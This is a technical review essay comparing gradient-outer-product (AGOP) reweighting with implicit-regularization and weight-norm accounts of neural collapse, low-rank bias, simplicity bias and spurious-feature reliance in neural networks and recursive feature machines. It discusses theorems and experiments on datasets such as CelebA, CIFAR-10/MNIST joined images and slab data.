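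For smooth activation functions, the gradient with respect to the first layer's weights is provably close to a matrix of rank one or two. One part points along the inputs weighted by their current errors, and the other along the spike. With $N$ examples, the spike part begins to matter when the spike's standard deviation exceeds roughly $N^{1/4}$, which is about 5 for 750 examples. Replacing the smooth activation with a ReLU weakens the part that depends on the errors. Experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and embeddings of CIFAR-10 images agreed with the theory.

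The spike is a property of the inputs, and the labels need not depend on it. If the initial weights are tiny, a few such updates can make $W$ nearly low-rank before any layer reweights its input by relevance to the prediction. The AGOP will then look low-rank too, because changing the input along a direction that $W$ maps to zero doesn't change the prediction. However, the theorems describe only one update, and for small and moderate spikes they assume that the weights are independent of the data, so they don't describe the gradient throughout training.

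### Where the two accounts coincide

In solved models, the AGOP and weight-norm accounts often describe the same solutions. Beaglehole and colleagues' theorem on the best kernel derives collapse from minimizing the training error plus the norm of the predictor. The fixed points of lin-RFM are critical points of a penalty on singular values, and for matching powers that penalty equals the smallest sum of squared weights in a deep linear network.

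The FACT version of the recursive feature machine fits the same pattern. Its kernel fit satisfies the optimality condition for a penalty on the norm of the predictor, and FACT is the optimality condition for a penalty on $\|W\|_F^2$. A fixed point of the loop is therefore a stationary point of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell(g(Wx_i), y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|g\|_{\mathcal{H}}^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|_F^2 ,$$

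where $g$ is the kernel predictor applied to the reweighted inputs. Because the AGOP update approximates the FACT update, Boix-Adsera and colleagues conclude that the original recursive feature machine can also be seen as an attempt to minimize an objective of this kind. Gan and Poggio had made a similar claim in 2024, with theoretical evidence limited to a single training example.

So the AGOP describes a procedure, and the norm describes what that procedure leaves unchanged once it stops. Both accounts are right, so the final weights of such a model alone can't distinguish them. The agreement extends to the one-step argument for collapse. With a linear kernel and no previous reweighting ($M = I$), the FACT matrix equals the AGOP, so using FACT in Deep RFM would collapse the classes just as completely.

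The coincidence has limits, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues stress that they know of no guarantee that gradient descent in a nonlinear network finds the weights of smallest norm, whereas they can measure the AGOP's agreement with trained weights. The norms also differ between models. In the theorem on the best kernel, the penalty applies to the predictor but not to the matrix $M$ that reweights the inputs, whereas weight decay penalizes every layer.

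### The number of directions

This difference in what the penalty covers affects how the classes are arranged. Under the Deep RFM theorem, $K$ classes end up along $K$ perpendicular directions in every later layer. $M$ is not penalized, so keeping a direction adds nothing to the penalty. But in the networks that Beaglehole and colleagues trained from small initial weights, the class means spread out evenly only near the end.

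The Deep RFM paper attributes the one clear structural difference between Deep RFM and trained networks to a low-rank bias. For this bias, it cites a study of matrix factorization by Li, Luo and Lyu and the proof by Súkeník and colleagues that full collapse is not optimal under weight penalties. Two of the proof's three authors, Súkeník and Mondelli, also worked on the Deep RFM paper. The AGOP account thus relies on the rival account to explain this difference.

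The neural feature ansatz could not have provided that explanation. In the linear model that Garrod and Keating analysed, with ten classes and three weight matrices, sorting the classes into five pairs gives a lower weight penalty than full collapse. If the layers are balanced, both solutions satisfy the ansatz exactly, with the same exponents. The AGOP agrees with either solution, so only the norm distinguishes them.

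The evidence for the mismatch is weaker than the argument for it. Beaglehole and colleagues measured how far the class means were from the ideal frame, but did not count directions. Súkeník and colleagues counted them, but in networks with strong weight decay. Nobody has proved that gradient descent prefers fewer directions in the small-initialization networks, which had no listed weight decay.

Deep RFM may also have extra directions because each layer fits its own predictor, which must reproduce all the labels from that layer's features alone. A nearly linear predictor needs about as many directions as there are classes to do this. A middle layer in a trained network can use fewer, because later ReLU layers can expand a compressed arrangement back into ten separate outputs.

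If this is the reason, the shortfall is stronger evidence against Deep RFM as a model of networks than against reweighting by the AGOP. The deep version of lin-RFM, whose layers share a single predictor, has fixed points that favour low rank. A nonlinear method with a shared predictor might also drop below $K$ directions, but Beaglehole and colleagues tested only the version with a separate predictor in each layer.

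### Collapse without weight decay or backpropagation

Defenders of the AGOP have a strong reply to this, because Deep RFM collapses its classes without weight decay or balance between layers, which the norm account usually relies on. Its kernel fits use no ridge penalty, and it solves a linear system at each layer with no error signal from later layers. Neither can be the cause here, though they may cause collapse in other systems.

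In the linear case, if a predictor reproduces the training labels, the square root of its AGOP maps each class to a single point, whatever the predictor's norm. Suppose $\beta^\top x = y$ on every training example. Adding to $\beta$ any matrix $u$ with $u^\top x = 0$ on all of them can make the norm as large as one likes, but the new predictor still reproduces the labels, so the classes still collapse. Someone who favours the norm account can correctly answer that a small norm enters through the fit, because kernel regression without a penalty selects the smallest-norm function in the kernel's function space that reproduces the labels. The collapse in the linear case does not depend on that choice.

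With nonlinear predictors, the norm matters. Suppose the label is $x_1$ and $x_2$ is an integer in every training example. Then $f = x_1$ and $f = x_1 + \sin(2\pi x_2)$ both fit all the labels. The first has slope zero along $x_2$, so the reweighting merges two examples of a class that differ only by 1 in $x_2$. The second has slope 6.28 along $x_2$ at every example, so the reweighting increases the distance between the same two examples from 1 to 6.28. A predictor chosen for its small norm tends to avoid such oscillations.

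In Deep RFM, the outer product causes collapse. The fit gives a predictor that varies little in directions it does not need, and multiplying by the AGOP shrinks distances along those directions. A small norm alone would not produce collapse, because the random maps between the reweightings make the NC1 ratio worse. A trained network may reach the same end state in another way, because the zero-gradient condition with weight decay constrains $W^\top W$ without any step that computes an AGOP.

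## How gradient reweighting would produce simplicity bias and spurious features

The accounts of collapse and low rank depend on the directions that the reweighting shrinks, while the account of simplicity bias depends on the directions it stretches. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Feature learning in neural networks and kernel machines that recursively learn features*, argued that the stretching makes a network rely on the easiest predictive input, whether or not that input has anything to do with the label. This was the first version of the paper that proposed the neural feature ansatz. They revised its experiments in later versions and published the work in *Science* in 2024.

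### The argument step by step

When two inputs predict the label equally well but the first predictor responds more steeply to one of them, that input gets larger entries in the AGOP, and the reweighting stretches it relative to the other. The next predictor can use the stretched input with smaller coefficients, so it relies on that input more, and its slopes along that input grow. The AGOP contains only slopes, not the reason an input predicts the label, so the reweighting treats ink marks on a photograph of a lesion the same way it treats the lesion.

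Gradient reweighting can also be useful. In SVHN, the label is the centre digit of a photograph that often shows its neighbours too. Both the networks and the RFM learned to give more weight to the centre columns. A kernel machine using the RFM's features reached 84.68% test accuracy, compared with 79.39% for the same type of kernel without them.

The steps of the argument have different kinds of support, and the support differs between RFMs and trained networks:

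| Step | In an RFM | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One predictive input is simpler than the others | Assumed | Assumed |
| The first predictor responds most to that input | Observed | Proved for one gradient step in special conditions, otherwise assumed |
| The model reweights its input by the AGOP | True by construction | Proved in special cases, observed approximately elsewhere |
| The next predictor relies on that input more | Proved for some linear cases, observed with kernels | Assumed |

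The 2022 preprint describes digits as "presumably" simpler than photographs but does not measure simplicity. The argument therefore predicts that a network will rely on whichever inputs have the steepest slopes. It explains simplicity bias only if simple inputs have the steepest slopes.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues do prove what happens in one gradient step. Let the network be $f(x) = g(Bx)$, where $B$ is the first weight matrix and starts at zero, and $g$ stands for all later layers, with $g(0) = 0$ and a nonzero gradient there. After one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate $\eta$,

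$$B = \eta\,\nabla g(0)\,v^\top, \qquad v = \sum_i y_i x_i .$$

Every row of $B$ is a multiple of $v$, so $B^\top B$ and the gradient outer product are both multiples of $vv^\top$, and the ansatz holds exactly. With equally many examples labelled 1 and −1, $v$ is proportional to the difference between the two class averages. The network therefore at first relies most on the input coordinates whose average value differs most between the classes.

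The evidence is weaker for longer training. Their proof for deep nonlinear networks averages over infinitely many networks. It also treats the upper-layer weights as fresh random draws where they appear in the gradient, although training makes those weights depend on the data. In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole and colleagues prove that an alignment responsible for much of the ansatz arises with high probability in particular high-dimensional settings. In *FACT*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues still describe the ansatz as an educated guess without a theoretical basis. That is a little harsh given these partial results, but it is fair for the networks in the experiments below.

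The last step in the table fits networks least well. Gradient descent changes a network's features and predictor at the same time, so there is no separate "next predictor", but the argument treats training as a sequence of rounds.

### Digits, a star and lipstick

The first experiment adapts a design by Shah and colleagues, who joined pairs of images and showed, by altering them, that networks ignore the harder half. Radhakrishnan and colleagues made 50,000 images by joining a CIFAR-10 photograph to an MNIST digit, with a different digit for each class of photograph, so that either half determined the label. They trained a network with five hidden layers of 64 neurons, starting from very small first-layer weights. In the trained network, the diagonal of the neural feature matrix, which shows how strongly the first layer responds to each pixel, was concentrated on the digit. The correlation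 between the neural feature matrix and the AGOP was 0.85.

This confirms that the network used the digits, but it is weak evidence about why, because an AGOP computed after training is zero along any input direction that the first layer's weights map to zero.

A second network of the same design was trained to tell planes from trucks using 1,000 images. A star in the corner, 7 pixels wide and 8 tall, indicated the class, and the network used only the star. This is a purer case than the digits because the star is meaningless, and a person shown a few of the images without being told about it would probably try to recognize the vehicles.

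The lipstick experiment uses a bias that nobody planted. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits labelled with attributes such as "smiling" or "wearing lipstick". A small network predicted the lipstick label with 90.79% accuracy, but the feature matrix pointed to the eyes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues then replaced part of every test face with the same part of one person's face:

| Test images | Accuracy | Change in percentage points |
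|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.79% | |
| Lips replaced | 87.13% | −3.66 |
| Eye region selected by the AGOP replaced | 63.57% | −27.22 |

The test set had equally many faces with and without lipstick, so guessing would score 50%. Replacing the eyes removed about two thirds of the network's advantage over guessing, and replacing the lips removed about 9%. The first version of the preprint reported losses of 35 points for the eyes and 5 for the lips in a similar experiment, so the larger effect of the eyes doesn't depend on one particular run.

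### Whether the two replacements are comparable

A person would look at the lips, whereas the AGOP selected the eye region because the prediction was sensitive to it. Altering a region selected for its sensitivity will almost always do more damage than altering one selected on other grounds. The gap between 27.22 and 3.66 points therefore partly reflects how the regions were chosen.

The number of altered pixels could also matter, but in a companion experiment the smaller alteration reduced accuracy more. The first version of the preprint describes a network that predicted whether a person wore earrings with 76.11% accuracy. Replacing the ears lowered its accuracy to 71.58%, and replacing the eyes lowered it to 53.25%. The ear mask covered 17,280 of the 27,648 values in a 96 × 96 colour image (62.5%), while the eye mask covered 426 (1.5%).

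Using a single donor is a problem in both experiments. If the donor wears heavy eye make-up, every altered face has the same cue for lipstick, so a network that used only the eyes would predict lipstick for everyone and score 50%. If the donor's eyes are ambiguous to the network, its predictions could instead depend on whatever small cues remain. Taking the eyes from a different, randomly chosen test face each time would avoid this and keep the ordinary variety of eyes in the test set.

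A fairer comparison would also include a region of the same size chosen at random, and the most sensitive pixels within the lips. Even without these controls, the experiment supports the conclusions that the network hardly needs the lips and that it depends heavily on a small area around the eyes. The network scores 87.13% with the wrong lips, and this result does not depend on how the eye region was selected. Eye make-up probably occurs with lipstick in these portraits, which would make it a spurious feature.

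### The same biases in recursive feature machines

An RFM has no layers of weights trained by gradient descent, so it can show whether the reweighting alone is enough to produce these biases. On the joined images, the diagonal of the RFM's matrix also masked the photograph and kept the digit. On the lipstick task, the RFM lost 39.06 points when the eyes were replaced and 6.02 when the lips were, so it depended on the eyes even more than the network did.

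Networks and RFMs also learn very similar features for a given task. On twelve CelebA tasks, the top eigenvectors of the network's first neural feature matrix and the RFM's matrix had correlations between 0.995 and 0.999. This similarity is less surprising given that the one-step result gives a top eigenvector along the difference between the class averages, and any method that uses the same portraits and labels is likely to find something close to that difference. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compare these eigenvectors to those of Fisherfaces, a classical linear method for labelled photographs of faces.

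The star test shows most clearly what happens over the rounds of reweighting. The training and validation data contained 500 planes and 53 trucks, and the test set had 800 of each. The star was yellow on trucks and black on planes. It affected at most 112 of the 27,648 values in an image, or 0.4%, so it hardly changed the distance between two images in an ordinary kernel. Kernel regression without reweighting fitted the training images perfectly but scored only 55.8% on the test set. A classifier that recognized every plane and 12% of the trucks would score about the same.

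Reweighting by the AGOP then raised the test accuracy to 100%. Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a ridge penalty to slow the process to three iterations so that they could watch it. Without the penalty, one iteration was enough. The first version of the preprint used a 5 × 5 square instead of a star and reached 99.94%. A neural network trained on the same square task had nearly 100% training accuracy early on, but its test accuracy rose from 85% to 99.68% only in the last 120 epochs, as the square appeared in its feature matrix.

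Only the matrix $M$ changes between iterations of the RFM, while the training images, the labels and the type of kernel stay the same. The rise from 55.8% to 100% is therefore good evidence that reweighting by the AGOP can turn a weak dependence on one input into a nearly exclusive one. The dependence helps here because the test images also carry the star. If they didn't, the model would still depend on the star just as strongly and would have no useful cue left.

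### Why the first predictor leans

The main objection is that computing an AGOP requires an existing predictor. If the first predictor favors the digits, the AGOP will reflect that preference and the reweighting will strengthen it, but neither explains where it came from. The CelebA experiments strengthen the objection, because the RFMs whose eigenvectors matched the networks ran for only one iteration. If the lipstick RFM was trained the same way, its reliance on the eyes came from an ordinary kernel fit and a single reweighting, with hardly any recursion to amplify a small preference.

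Defenders of the AGOP can reply that the initial bias may be tiny and that the loop amplifies it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues compare feature learning to boosting, which builds an accurate predictor by repeatedly applying a weak one. The repetition works as long as the estimated AGOP stands out from the noise.

The two-variable example for lin-RFM shows the effect. Its single measurement, $2z_1 + z_2 = 2$, is equivalent to fitting two training examples, the input (2, 1) with label 2 and the input (−2, −1) with label −2. Either coordinate alone determines the label, but the first, $x_1$, is twice as large. With the power $\alpha = 1/4$, the ratio $z_2/z_1$ halves in every round, so $x_1$'s share of the prediction rises from 80% after the first fit to 89% after the second and 94% after the third.

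The loop also works with a much smaller advantage. If the input is (1.1, 1), so that $x_1$ is only 10% larger, the rule for the ratio becomes $r_{\text{new}} = r^{4\alpha}/1.1$:

| Fit | $\alpha = 1/8$ | $\alpha = 1/4$ | $\alpha = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.826 | 0.751 |
| 3 | 0.846 | 0.751 | 0.513 |
| 4 | 0.836 | 0.683 | 0.239 |
| 5 | 0.831 | 0.621 | 0.052 |
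| Limit | 0.826 | 0 | 0 |

Five fits turn a 10% advantage into almost exclusive reliance on the favored feature when $\alpha = 1/2$, but when $\alpha = 1/8$ the preference grows only slightly before leveling off. The reply therefore works only if the power is at least 1/4, which corresponds to $s = 1/2$ in the neural feature ansatz.

A rough calculation shows how the loop could single out a star from thousands of other values. Suppose the class averages differ by 1 in each of the 100 values that belong to the star and by 0.2 in each of the 27,500 others. Suppose also that each fit is a linear predictor whose slopes are proportional to the differences between the class averages, as after one gradient step, and that each round weights every value by its squared slope. Because the other values are so numerous, the star initially accounts for 8% of the gap between the predictions for the two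 classes. It accounts for 69% after one reweighting and 99.9% after two.

The reply is sound for these linear cases, but it leaves the question open because the loop's choice depends on how the coordinates are scaled. If the two coordinates have the same size, the ratio starts at 1 and stays there for every power. Multiplying $x_2$ by four in the original example would make the loop choose $x_2$ without changing the information in either coordinate. The fixed-point theorem that Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove for the linear loop doesn't determine the first fit or extend to nonlinear networks.

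The initial preference must therefore come from something outside the AGOP. In the one-step result, it comes from gradient descent and the class averages. Digits of one class have their strokes in roughly the same places, while photographs of one class show their subject in varied positions and against varied backgrounds, so the class averages probably differ much more in the digit half. For kernel machines, Zhu and colleagues' result on sparse functions suggests another source: the first fit detects variables that affect the label on their own before those that matter only in products.

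Other researchers trace the preference to the first fit itself. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) show how ridge regression's reliance on a spurious input depends on the covariance of the data and the strength of the penalty. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* uses the kernel that describes very wide networks to argue that nonlinear architectures inevitably favour shortcuts. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, still describe the precise mechanism as not fully understood. *How Do Neural Networks Learn?*, UC San Diego's press release about the *Science* paper, quotes a member of the team as saying only that the team's mechanism explains "at least some of" how networks attend selectively.

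### Detecting reliance and explaining it

The AGOP can help find a spurious feature even if it did not cause the network to use that feature. Detection requires only a trained predictor with gradients. One computes the matrix, looks for inputs with large diagonal entries, and alters those inputs to see whether the predictions change. In the lipstick and earring tasks, this procedure identified the eyes as a spurious feature without anyone suspecting them in advance.

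Evidence also suggests that the diagonal finds the inputs that suffice for a prediction. On six CelebA tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues kept only the 1.4% to 3.4% of pixels that the RFM ranked highest and refitted the model. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 3.8 points on all six. For glasses, it rose from 90.92% to 94.06% with 1.42% of the pixels.

Claiming that the reweighting made the network depend on the eyes is stronger than claiming that the diagonal detects this dependence. Successful detection is no evidence for the stronger claim, because the diagonal would look the same if early gradient steps or weight decay had produced the dependence. For RFMs, the star experiment compares the same kernel machine with and without the reweighting. The published network experiments include no equivalent comparison. Such an experiment would train a network on the joined images while preventing the first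 layer from stretching the digit half more than the photograph half, and then check whether the later layers still depend more on the digit than on the photograph.

Detection can also fail because slopes describe only small changes near the training points. Take the predictor $f = \tanh(10x_1) + 0.01x_2$, with both inputs always 1 or −1. Flipping $x_1$ changes the prediction by 2, and flipping $x_2$ changes it by 0.02. But $\tanh$ is almost flat at 10 and −10, so the slope along $x_1$ is less than a millionth at every training point, and the AGOP ranks $x_2$ far ahead. The AGOP could similarly miss the main cue of a predictor that separates its classes with a steep step between them. Flipping or replacing inputs reveals the cue only if the test includes inputs that the AGOP ranks low.

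## Whether implicit regularization explains simplicity bias better

Reweighting by the AGOP requires a predictor that already relies more on one input than on others. Theories of implicit regularization attribute that preference to gradient descent itself. Testing these theories requires data in which "simple" has a definite meaning.

### One simple feature against many complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built such data from one-dimensional blocks. In a linear block, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. In a $k$-slab block, the classes alternate in $k$ bands, and a classifier that reads only this block needs $k-1$ linear pieces. A block's complexity is the number of pieces it needs, which is one for a linear block, four for a five-slab block and six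 for a seven-slab block. An input usually has 50 coordinates, one simple and 49 complex, each of which determines the label by itself.

Shah and colleagues test which features a trained network uses by randomizing them. In every test example, they replace a feature's value with the value from another randomly drawn example, leaving the other features and the label unchanged. The feature keeps its usual range but no longer carries information about the label. They then compute the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC), which is 1.0 if the network's scores still separate the classes perfectly and about 0.5 if the scores are no better than chance.

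| Data | AUC after randomizing the simple feature | AUC after randomizing all complex features |
|---|---|---|
| One linear block, 49 five-slab blocks | 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.00 |
| One five-slab block, 49 seven-slab blocks | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit joined to a photograph | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.00 |

The synthetic rows cover fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and the last row covers four standard image classifiers. All of them could have learned the complex features. Without the simple feature, networks reached 100% accuracy on the synthetic data with the same number of examples, and GoogLeNet reached 95.4% on the photographs alone. Even when the data had 249 complex features and a single simple one, a network with 2,000 hidden neurons used only the simple feature. For the joined images, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that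 networks do attend to the photographs under a method that treats the top-ranked spectral directions as the most important features.

Simplicity bias can also reduce accuracy. Shah and colleagues made the linear block noisy, so it could predict at most 95% of labels, and paired it with 49 seven-slab blocks that predicted all of them. They chose the best of 180 training settings for each of six networks. Test accuracy was about 95%, and fell to 50% when they randomized the noisy block.

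They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The first coordinate of each example equals its label (1 or −1). The second is a three-slab feature, which is 1 or −1 at random in one class and always 0 in the other. The remaining coordinates are noise. With $d$ coordinates and at least on the order of $d^2$ examples, a constant number of large-batch gradient steps makes the weights on the linear coordinate roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on the slab coordinate.

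Shah and colleagues saw this as a problem for theories in which gradient descent maximizes the margin, the distance from the data to the decision boundary. A classifier that used all the features would have a much larger margin than one that used only the linear feature. If gradient descent favours large margins, it should have found a classifier that uses all the features.

### The smallest weights that separate the classes

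Measuring the margin differently removes the difficulty. The preference for small weights that explains collapse without weight decay also applies here. Chizat and Bach showed that, for a very wide two-layer network, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss tends toward the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 with the correct sign. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) worked out which features that network uses.

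One definition of simplicity bias is based on input directions rather than a count of linear pieces. A model $f$ has the bias if there is a projection $P$ onto a few input directions that meets two conditions. First, replacing the part of an input outside those directions with the same part of another example hardly changes the output. Second, a new model trained only on the part outside those directions still predicts well. The second condition excludes networks that ignore directions because they are useless for prediction.

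Their main theorem assumes that the coordinates are independent once the label is known. One coordinate separates the classes linearly, with values of at least $\gamma$ in one class and at most $-\gamma$ in the other. Every other coordinate can take the value 0 in one class and both 1 and −1 in the other, so no single threshold on it separates the classes. The network is infinitely wide and starts in the "rich" regime, in which its first-layer weights move far from their initial values. If $\gamma \ge 1$ and training converges, the final network consists of two kinds of neuron that depend only on the linear coordinate, however many other predictive coordinates exist.

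The smallest-weight solution avoids the three-slab feature, for example, because this more complex feature needs more weight than the linear one to reach the same score. With the linear coordinate at 1 and −1, a network of total weight one can give every example a score of at least 0.35. With the slab coordinate alone, it can guarantee at most 0.10, because it needs one neuron for each side of zero and a negative constant between them.

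The advantage the simple feature needs depends on its scale. For one linear and one three-slab coordinate, a direct calculation shows that the smallest-weight network ignores the slab as long as the linear coordinate's scale $\gamma$ is at least about 0.30, well below what the general theorem requires. When $\gamma$ is below 0.30, the network uses the slab too.

Morwani and colleagues tested the definition by training a network with 100 hidden neurons on 2,048-dimensional feature vectors from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. On a two-class set of ordinary photographs, accuracy was 93.1%. It fell only to 89.9% when they swapped all but one direction between images, but to 49.5% when they swapped that one direction. On photographs of birds against land or water, accuracy was 91.9% with no swapping, 91.5% after swapping all but three directions, and 62.5% after swapping those three. Swapping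 the supposedly irrelevant directions still changed the network's scores by a quarter or more, so the invariance is weaker than in the synthetic data.

### Neurons that cluster early in training

The smallest-weight argument describes where training ends. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) describes how training gets there, for finite-width networks and data that need not be linearly separable. It assumes a two-layer network trained on the cross-entropy loss with infinitely small gradient steps, starting from weights close to zero.

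While the weights are tiny, all outputs are near zero, so every example affects the weights equally and the neurons hardly influence each other. A neuron whose incoming weights point in the direction $v$ then grows at a rate given by

$$G(v) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,[v^\top x_i]_+ ,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $y_i$ is 1 or −1 and $[\cdot]_+$ is the ReLU. They prove that the neurons that come to matter align with the directions where $|G|$ is largest, and that all other neurons stay negligible in comparison. These directions depend on the data but not on the number of neurons. The alignment lasts until the weights reach ordinary size, provided that no training example is perpendicular to one of these directions. The proofs use a slightly smoothed ReLU and an odd number of input dimensions.

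For the three-slab data without the noise coordinates, the growth rate is 0.25 along the linear coordinate and 0.125 along the slab. When a neuron on the linear coordinate has grown 1,000-fold, one growing at the slab's rate has grown 32-fold. If the linear coordinate is shrunk to $\pm\gamma$, the fastest-growing neurons use both features once $\gamma$ falls below about 0.58. Adding bias terms to the network lowers this threshold to 0.30, the same value at which the smallest-weight solution begins to use the slab. For this dataset, the beginning and end of training favour the same features.

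The growth rate also applies to the choice between a five-slab and a seven-slab feature, which the theorem of Morwani and colleagues does not cover. Neither feature separates the classes linearly, and Shah and colleagues set the band probabilities so that both classes have the same mean and variance. The average absolute value still differs between the classes, and with the band positions they used, the difference is 2.7 times as large for the five-slab feature. A neuron that responds to the five-slab feature therefore starts to grow 2.7 times as fast, which is consistent with the networks using only that feature.

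Later stages are harder to analyse. Tsoy and Konstantinov treat data with an XOR pattern, in which each class clusters around two opposite points on its own axis. Assuming that a network with four neurons converges to these four directions, a much larger network converges to the same four and loses any others it had. Their simulations support the assumption but do not prove it.

They checked for such forgetting in a ResNet-18 with initial weights 32 times smaller than usual. Each training image joined a digit to a photograph, and the digit always matched the photograph's class. At intervals during training, they fitted a linear classifier to recognize the photographs from the network's last-layer features, using test images that paired digits and photographs at random. The classifier's accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% for a network trained on photographs alone, and fell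 by 8.1 percentage points between epochs 64 and 256. Without any penalty on the classifier, accuracy did not fall, but the classifier needed much larger weights, so the information about the photographs had become fainter but had not disappeared.

### Which features low-degree filtering selects first

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* extends the analysis of small initial weights to deep networks. If each layer starts with much smaller weights than the one before it, the layers learn roughly in sequence. Let $z_i$ be the vector that reaches a layer from example $i$. To leading order, the growth of the layer's neurons depends on two statistics,

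$$\hat u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i z_i, \qquad \hat C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i z_i z_i^\top .$$

The vector $\hat u$ is largest along directions in which the data's average value differs between the classes, and the matrix $\hat C$ is largest along directions in which the average squared value differs. The procedure keeps only the direction of $\hat u$ and the leading eigenvectors of $\hat C$, then passes the result through a random nonlinear map to the next layer. A feature becomes learnable once its correlation with the label exceeds the sampling noise. On a CIFAR-10 task of telling animals from vehicles, this one-pass procedure matched networks early in layer-by-layer gradient descent, especially with little data.

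The paper concerns how many examples a feature needs, not simplicity bias, but its statistics can be computed for the slab data. The linear coordinate appears only in $\hat u$, and the three-slab coordinate only in $\hat C$, where it has the largest eigenvalue. The procedure would therefore keep both coordinates, but Shah's networks do not. In real gradient descent, the push from $\hat u$ acts at full strength from the start, while the push from $\hat C$ is proportional to the neuron's own tiny weights, so the linear feature gets a head start. With five and seven slabs, both statistics are zero on average, so the first layer has nothing to select. Low-degree filtering thus explains why some features are learned first, but not why a network permanently ignores the others.

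### Five questions on which to compare the accounts

The table gives each account's predictions. Some of the AGOP account's predictions are inferences from its mechanism, since Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not state one for every case.

| Question | AGOP reweighting | Implicit regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Which feature wins if both predict perfectly? | The one with the steeper slopes in the first fit | The one that needs smaller weights or lets neurons grow faster |
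| What if one feature is scaled up? | Reliance shifts toward it | Reliance shifts toward it, at a point that depends on complexity |
| What do larger initial weights do? | Weaken the bias | Leave a bias, but one that needs a larger simple feature |
| How does the bias change over training? | It grows as the weights reweight the input | It starts with the first steps and can intensify late |
| Do models without gradient descent have it? | Yes, if they reweight by the AGOP | Yes, if they prefer small norms |

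**Equally predictive features.** The AGOP account has a difficulty here, because complex features tend to have steeper slopes. On the three-slab data, the predictor

$$f = a\,x_1 + (1-a)(2x_2^2 - 1)$$

reproduces every label for any $a$. Its AGOP has the entry $a^2$ for the linear coordinate and $8(1-a)^2$ for the slab. If the first fit relies equally on both, the reweighting stretches the slab more. It favours the linear coordinate only if $a$ is above 0.74, so the first predictor must already lean strongly toward the simple feature. Such a lean is plausible when data are scarce, since a kernel machine in many dimensions detects linear effects first, but in that case the scarcity of data does much of the explaining.

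Much evidence shows that networks prefer the linear feature. In addition to the slab results, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that adding a linear shortcut can stop a two-layer network from learning an XOR pattern from a number of examples that would otherwise be enough. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) tests a simple feature that narrows the choice of label without determining it. In the training images, the digit 1 appeared with cars and cats. The trained network labelled 99.7% of test images with that digit as a car or a cat, and used the photograph to decide which. It labelled 99% of the dogs paired with a 1 as cats. Retraining the last layer on correctly distributed data raised accuracy from 49% to 68%, still below the 88% of a network trained on photographs alone.

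*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) proposes a third explanation, that networks behave as if they minimized the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to correct its errors. If so, a network should always learn a shortcut that predicts perfectly, but should replace an imperfect one with a complex feature once there are enough examples. The paper's networks followed this pattern on a partly synthetic benchmark. The noisy slab experiment fits the explanation less well. With 40,000 examples, correcting the ambiguous tenth of the labels would take about 4,000 bits, probably far more than describing the extra thresholds of a seven-slab classifier, yet the networks never switched to one.

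Both accounts correctly predict that enlarging a feature makes a network rely on it more. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024) analysed two-layer networks in the first training steps, when they behave almost like linear models. A spurious feature's contribution grows in proportion to its squared length times its correlation with the class. Suppose each of two classes has 500 examples, and a spurious feature appears in 475 of one and 25 of the other. If the true and spurious features have equal length, the true feature's contribution grows slightly faster (0.50 against 0.45). If the spurious feature is twice as long, its contribution grows 3.6 times as fast as the true feature's.

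A little later in training, the noise in each feature matters too. If the ratio of noise to length is a tenth as large for the spurious feature as for the true feature, the true feature contributes at most about 0.14 to an output whose target is 1 or −1.

The choice of optimizer can change a network's preference for simple features. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) varies the brightness of a spurious pixel in images of digits. When the pixel is faint, stochastic gradient descent generalizes better than Muon, an optimizer that learns features at more even speeds. When the pixel is bright, Muon generalizes better, because it learns the pixel and the digit together while gradient descent concentrates on the pixel. This supports the view that the preference comes from the training procedure. It doesn't rule out the AGOP explanation, because the weights of the Muon-trained networks might also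 follow an AGOP, though a different one.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the ansatz holds better near zero initialization, so larger initial weights should reduce simplicity bias if reweighting causes it. Shah and colleagues multiplied the initial weights by factors from 0.1 to 10 under two common initialization schemes, and the networks did not use the seven-slab features in any case. But the bias was already total, so the experiment could not have detected a moderate change. Shah and colleagues also did not measure the AGOP.

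Better evidence comes from the "lazy" regime, in which the first-layer weights barely move and the network behaves like a kernel machine with a fixed kernel. Morwani and colleagues prove that simplicity bias can survive there, but only for one specific dataset and when the linear coordinate is at least seven times as large as the others. In experiments on joined digits and photographs, the first-layer weights kept a high rank throughout training, yet two directions determined the prediction. Accuracy was 99.5% after swapping the other directions and 49.8% after swapping those two. The first layer hardly changed, so it cannot have learned to stretch the digit, and learned reweighting is therefore not necessary for the bias in these networks. An RFM normally starts from the identity matrix, so it has no corresponding initialization scale to vary.

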